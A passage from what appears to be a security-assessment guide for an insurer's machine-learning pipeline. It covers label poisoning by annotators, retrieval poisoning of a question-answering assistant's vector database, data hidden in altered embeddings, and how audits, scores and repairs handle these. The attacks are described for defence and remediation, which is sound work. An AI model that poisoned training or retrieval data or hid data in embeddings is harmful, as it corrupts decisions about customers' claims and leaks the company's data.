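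For the insurer, data hidden in altered embeddings is a smaller risk than direct export of the embeddings. An engineer who can copy a backup out of the company can usually take the chunks' text too, and the analysts can already export every embedding unaltered. Wanger argues that hidden data is easier to deny and that a large direct export would attract attention. To check the second point, the assessor exports the embeddings of some marked documents to a test server outside the company and sees whether anyone asks about it.

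Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, signs each embedding together with hashes of its source text and the name of the model that produced it. Any later change to the embedding makes the signature check fail. Signing does not alter the embeddings, so it does not affect retrieval quality. However, some databases save space by storing only an approximation of each embedding, and the check would fail on these approximations even without an attack.

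A signature also cannot reveal a change made before signing. The engineer in Wanger's scenario controls the program that creates the embeddings, so a separate service that the engineer cannot change has to create and sign them. The assessor tests this on a copy by altering one number before signing and another after it. The verifier should catch the second change. If the first gets a valid signature, the engineer could hide data in the same way.

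A company that doesn't use signatures can check its stored embeddings by embedding the texts again with the same model and comparing the results, allowing for tiny rounding differences. This check would also reveal whether an attacker with direct write access had given a false tariff the embedding of a common question to make it rank first regardless of its wording. The insurer should check all 300,000 embeddings, because a random sample could easily miss a few altered ones.

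## What standard reviews find and miss, and how to rate the findings

The checks on the insurer's pipeline found six serious flaws. Annotators can change any number of the labels assigned to them, and analysts can rewrite the training data through the role their notebooks use. The training job always downloads the newest version of the base model. The assistant filters chunks by permission only after the search, and the analytics team can export every embedding. A developer's demonstration copy of the vector database accepts connections from the internet and has a known vulnerability.

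### What the usual activities would find

The table gives estimates of whether each activity, as companies normally perform it, would find each flaw. The estimates come from reasoning about how the activities work, not from measurement.

| Flaw | Threat modelling | Code review | Vulnerability scan | Access review | Penetration test | Supplier questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators without limits | Perhaps | No | No | No | No | No |
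| Notebook role that reaches the training data | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Unpinned base model | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No | No | No |
| Permission filter after search | No | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Readable embedding export | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Exposed vector database | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Threat modelling may identify threats from the annotators and the publisher of the base model, because both appear on the diagram as outside parties. It will do so only if someone asks what they could do with the access they already have. STRIDE tends to miss threats like the notebook path, which runs through several components. Threat modelling is also likely to miss the demonstration database, because it is not on the diagram.

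Code reviewers often insist on fixed versions of software packages, and some would apply the same rule to a model. They can also see from the code what the assistant does when its filter leaves no chunks. But the annotators, the analysts and the export all use functions that work as intended, so reviewers will find no mistake in that code.

A scanner could detect only one of the six flaws, the one in the vector database, and only if the database's machine is on the scanner's target list.

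The access review misses all six, although three of them are about permissions. The annotators, analysts and analytics team each have permissions that suit their jobs. The assistant's account is supposed to read every chunk, and the base model's publisher has no account at the insurer.

Penetration testers would probably find the open database on the first day. They might find the notebook path if they obtained an analyst's login, and the filter's weakness if they used the assistant as an ordinary employee. They would not normally falsify labels or break into another company's model repository, and many would ignore an export that contains only numbers.

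A labelling company can truthfully answer a questionnaire about staff vetting and encryption without mentioning that nobody checks the labels. The insurer sent no questionnaire to the publisher of a free model. The publisher's own documents may not cover security either, since Appel found that existing documentation standards for models leave it out.

### Which flaws need a new test

The insurer could catch four of the six by extending checks it already does. An access review that follows paths through jobs and roles would find the notebook role, and one that treats embeddings as copies of the text would flag the export. A scan of every machine in the inventory would find the demonstration database. For the base model, the insurer can add a rule to its code review. RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection* describes such a rule for Bandit, a free scanner for Python code, that flags code that loads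 a model without a fixed version.

A standard review includes neither the poisoning test needed for the annotators nor the marked-document test needed for the filter. A penetration tester might find the filter's weakness by luck, but only by asking a question whose closest chunks are all forbidden.

### What published assessments found

Published assessments provide only a partial check of the table because most examine open-source software. Companies have little reason to publish the weaknesses of their own pipelines.

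An early example is a review of YOLOv7, a program that recognises objects in images, by the security company Trail of Bits. Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*, spent two engineer-weeks on the threat model and two on the code review. Six of the 13 attack scenarios in the threat model involve a compromised dataset, but all 12 numbered findings came from the code review. The five most severe could let an attacker run commands, for instance by hiding code in a configuration file. Only one of the 12 findings describes altered training data. The program's instructions had users download images over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the same network could have replaced them.

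The gap between six scenarios and one finding is understandable, because a code reviewer can see how a program fetches its data but not whether the labels in that data are correct.

Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) covers a chatbot that answers technical questions using retrieved documents. Its most severe finding is that an attacker could post a false discussion on a forum just before the program collected new documents, then delete it straight afterwards. The forum's moderators would never see the discussion, but its text would stay in the vector database.

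Two other findings were programming mistakes. One let a commenter forge a whole discussion, including its authors' names, which would defeat a filter that trusts particular people. The other was in a library and could expose a second collection in the same database. Prompt injection, the most discussed attack on language models, was possible but could only increase costs.

In late 2024 and early 2025, Korczynski and Korczynski of the security company Ada Logics audited 25 popular open-source AI projects. They spent four hours reading each project's code and found 10 flaws specific to AI. They identified one of these from the threat model alone and could not point to a faulty line of code. The application was meant to answer questions about documents from untrusted sources, but a single malicious document could make it give harmful health advice or ignore the other documents.

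None of the 25 projects verified a signature, checksum or provenance record for the data they fetched, so the insurer's flaw, an unpinned base model, is probably common.

The largest of the four assessments covers ExecuTorch, which runs models on phones and other small devices. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) reports 42 findings from nine engineer-weeks of work. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for failures, produced 23 of them. Existing rules for three code-analysis tools produced only one, which fuzzing also found. Five rules that the team wrote during the audit produced three numbered findings and 26 further instances of known problems.

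Sorted by activity, the findings look like this. The split is partly an inference from how the reports describe each flaw.

| Activity | YOLOv7 | Ask Astro | 25 projects | ExecuTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling or study of the design | 0 | 1 | At least 1 | 0 |
| Code review, by hand or with tools | 12 | 3 | Up to 9 | 19 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 0 | Nearly 50 bugs in one project | 23 |
| Check for known vulnerabilities in dependencies | 0 | 0 | 20 projects affected | 0 |
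| Access review, penetration test or questionnaire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results fit the insurer's table where the two can be compared. Code review finds mistakes in code, and studying the design reveals flaws in how a system trusts its data. The zeros in the last row are not evidence against access reviews or penetration tests, because source code has no staff accounts to review or live network to attack.

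*As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, by the security consultancy Praetorian, provides some evidence from a running system, an internal chatbot that scanned questions for signs of an attack. The critical flaw was a single wrong setting in the connection between the application and its AI service. Testers who only tried to trick the model could have missed it. The same applies to the insurer's filter, which is part of the assistant rather than the language model.

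Even a long audit is incomplete. Cygan and colleagues were convinced that more severe flaws remained in ExecuTorch and advised against using it to load models from untrusted sources. They concentrated on loading and running models, so their 42 findings provide little evidence about whether anyone could tamper with a model's training. OSTIF, the open-source fund that commissioned the audit, reports that the maintainers have since worked with the auditors to resolve the findings.

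### What CVSS measures

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The scorer records how an attacker reaches the software, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do something. The scorer then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Two flaws in ExecuTorch show how much a severity score can depend on the assumed attack. In both, a calculation produces a number too large for its allotted space, which may let a malicious model run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-335* (2026) lists a score of 9.8, assuming a network attack that needs no user action. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026) lists 5.9, assuming a local attack that needs a user's involvement. The second entry also uses a newer version of CVSS and records that no exploit has been reported,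 so the attacker's position explains only part of the difference.

Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 641 AI-related vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2025. But of the insurer's six flaws, only the one in the vector database has a CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues give to a known flaw. The other five are in the insurer's own settings and procedures, which such catalogues do not cover.

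The insurer could calculate a CVSS score for the annotators' access anyway. In version 3.1, an easy attack over the network that requires an ordinary login and affects only integrity would get 6.5 if the scorer rates the damage to integrity as high, or 4.3 if the scorer rates it as low, perhaps because each annotator controls only 2.5% of the labels. Either score would be the same for one annotator as for 40, and the same whether somebody noticed the attack in a day or it lasted a year. Version 4.0 has an optional metric for how well a system recovers, but that metric does not change the score.

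### Other ways to rate a flaw

Trail of Bits rates findings on severity and on the difficulty of the attack. It rates difficulty as high if the attacker needs privileged access, and 11 of the 12 YOLOv7 findings have that rating. An annotator's access at the insurer would probably count as privileged too, although 40 people have it and misusing it takes no skill.

The severity of poisoning was also difficult to judge. Crighton and colleagues rated a weak check on video addresses as low severity because it affected only live use, and wrote that it would be more severe during training. But they also rated the unencrypted download of training images as low. A year later, Trail of Bits rated the poisoning of Ask Astro's database as high. The systems and attacks differed, so this may not be a change of policy, but a company cannot assume that two assessors will rate poisoning the same way.

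OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to AI agents. An early version from 2025 combines a flaw's CVSS score with a score for traits of the agent, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. This would be useful if the insurer let its assistant send emails or approve payments. It is less useful for the claims classifier, which is not an agent. It also relies on a CVSS score, which an excessive permission usually doesn't have.

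Foundjem and colleagues propose a severity score that a neural network learns from code, model files and threat reports. They check it against CVE entries and the costs of real incidents, neither of which is likely to contain much about false labels. A learned score may also be hard to defend to a manager who asks why one repair should come before another.

### A rating in four parts

The insurer can instead rate each flaw from 1 to 3 on four questions.

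| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker position: who can do it? | A few trusted employees | Dozens of insiders, or an outsider with a stolen login | Anyone on the internet |
| Effect on behaviour: what changes? | A few decisions or answers | A chosen kind of claim or question | Any decision or answer |
| Chance of detection: who would notice? | An existing check would raise an alert | The records exist, but someone has to look | No existing check or record would show it |
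| Cost of reversal: what does it take to undo? | Hours | Days or weeks | Nobody can fully undo it |

The effect of a flaw that leaks data without changing behaviour is how much data it reveals. The ratings below assume that the assistant uses the unfiltered chunks whenever its filter removes every chunk.

| Flaw | Position | Effect | Detection | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators without limits | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
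| Notebook role | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unpinned base model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Filter after search | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Embedding export | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Exposed vector database | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the numbers doesn't help much, because four of the six flaws would get a 9. Position and effect are a better guide to the order of repair. The exposed database comes first, followed by the base model and the notebook role. Fixing the base model takes little work, since the insurer only has to specify a version and keep a copy.

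The other two numbers, for detection and reversal, determine what else the insurer has to do. A 3 for detection means that an attack could have happened without setting off an alert, so the insurer should look for past attacks as well as fix the flaw. A 3 for reversal is a reason to cut off access the same day, even if the proper repair takes a month. The export and the database both score 3 for reversal because nobody can take back a copied document.

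These numbers are still judgments, so the assessor should write a reason beside each one and revise the number after testing. If testing shows that 250 planted labels have no effect on the classifier, the annotators' effect rating falls to 1. A rating also applies only to the installation assessed. For example, Trail of Bits notes that the library flaw in Ask Astro exposes private documents only if they share a database with the public chatbot.

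### Repairing six weeks of poisoning

Suppose a comparison by garage exposes the dishonest annotator after six weekly training runs have used the false labels, so all six classifiers are in doubt. Suppose also that each week 40,000 new claims go through the classifier and then to the annotators, who label 1,000 each.

The insurer withdraws the annotator's access and stops the automatic run, because Sunday's training would otherwise produce a seventh doubtful classifier. It keeps the six models, their data snapshots and the labelling log as evidence. Meanwhile, it can return to the last classifier from before the six runs. Someone has to approve that version again, because the live service should reject old models. That classifier will also be slightly out of date, so investigators should handle all the garage's claims themselves.

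The repair starts from the last trusted snapshot, the most recent frozen copy of the data made before the first false label. The annotator may have added false labels before the first one anyone noticed, so investigators work backwards through that person's labels for the garage until they match those of the other annotators. If the insurer has no snapshots, or its log does not name the annotators, it may have to distrust the whole dataset. Relabelling 2 million records at one minute each would take about 33,000 hours.

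Restoring the snapshot alone would discard six weeks of labels. Of those 240,000 labels, 234,000 came from the other 39 annotators, and the insurer can add them back after checking them for similar patterns. Other people relabel the remaining 6,000, which takes about 100 hours. The held-back test records need to be checked and relabelled in the same way, because the dishonest annotator labelled some of them too.

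If the labelling tool displays the classifier's decision, honest annotators may also have copied the poisoned classifiers' mistakes. The insurer should then have someone relabel all of the garage's recent claims without seeing that decision.

A single training run on the cleaned data replaces all six classifiers, because the insurer starts from the base model every week. A company that continues training last week's model has to return to weights from before the first false label, because deleting a false record from the data does not remove what the model has learned from it.

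The insurer also has to correct past decisions. The six classifiers handled 240,000 claims, and the assessor runs all of them through the new one. If the old and new classifiers disagree on 2% of claims, as two untampered versions might, 4,800 claims need review, too many to investigate quickly. At its usual share, the garage submitted about 120 of the claims, and about 36 of those deserved an investigation, so the review should start with the garage's claims.

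Removing poisoned documents does not require retraining the model, but deleting the original is not enough, as Ask Astro's forum posts showed. Trail of Bits recommends automatically removing deleted sources from the vector database and having people regularly check for false documents that are still online. It also recommends recording moderators' actions in the lineage records, which would help the insurer determine when a false document was available to employees.

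### When to assess again

The insurer cannot repeat the whole assessment for every weekly classifier, so automatic checks on the data, files and decisions have to cover ordinary retraining. A larger change should lead to a new assessment of the parts it affects.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new data source, labelling company or rule for assigning claims | The data-flow diagram and the poisoning test |
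| A new role, scheduled job or storage location | The search for permission paths |
| A new base model, tokenizer or training method | The file checks, the trigger tests and the comparison with a trusted classifier |
| A new vector database, embedding model or search setting | The tests with marked and planted documents |
| New tools for the assistant, or a new group of users | The threat model, and tests that record actions as well as answers |
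| A newly published flaw in a component | A check of every copy in the inventory |
| An incident | The test that should have caught it, and a search for similar flaws elsewhere |

Some of these changes look too small to mention, so the insurer should not rely on people to report them. For example, an engineer can edit one number in a settings file to increase the number of chunks a search returns from ten to 200, and a data scientist can edit one line to switch to a newer base model. The insurer can set up its code repository to require a security reviewer's approval for changes to certain files, and have the cloud service send an alert when someone creates a role.

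The assessor should also repeat the inventory search once a year, even if nothing on the list has happened. The developer who copied the vector database for a demonstration did not edit any of those files or create a role, so the security team would not have received an alert.
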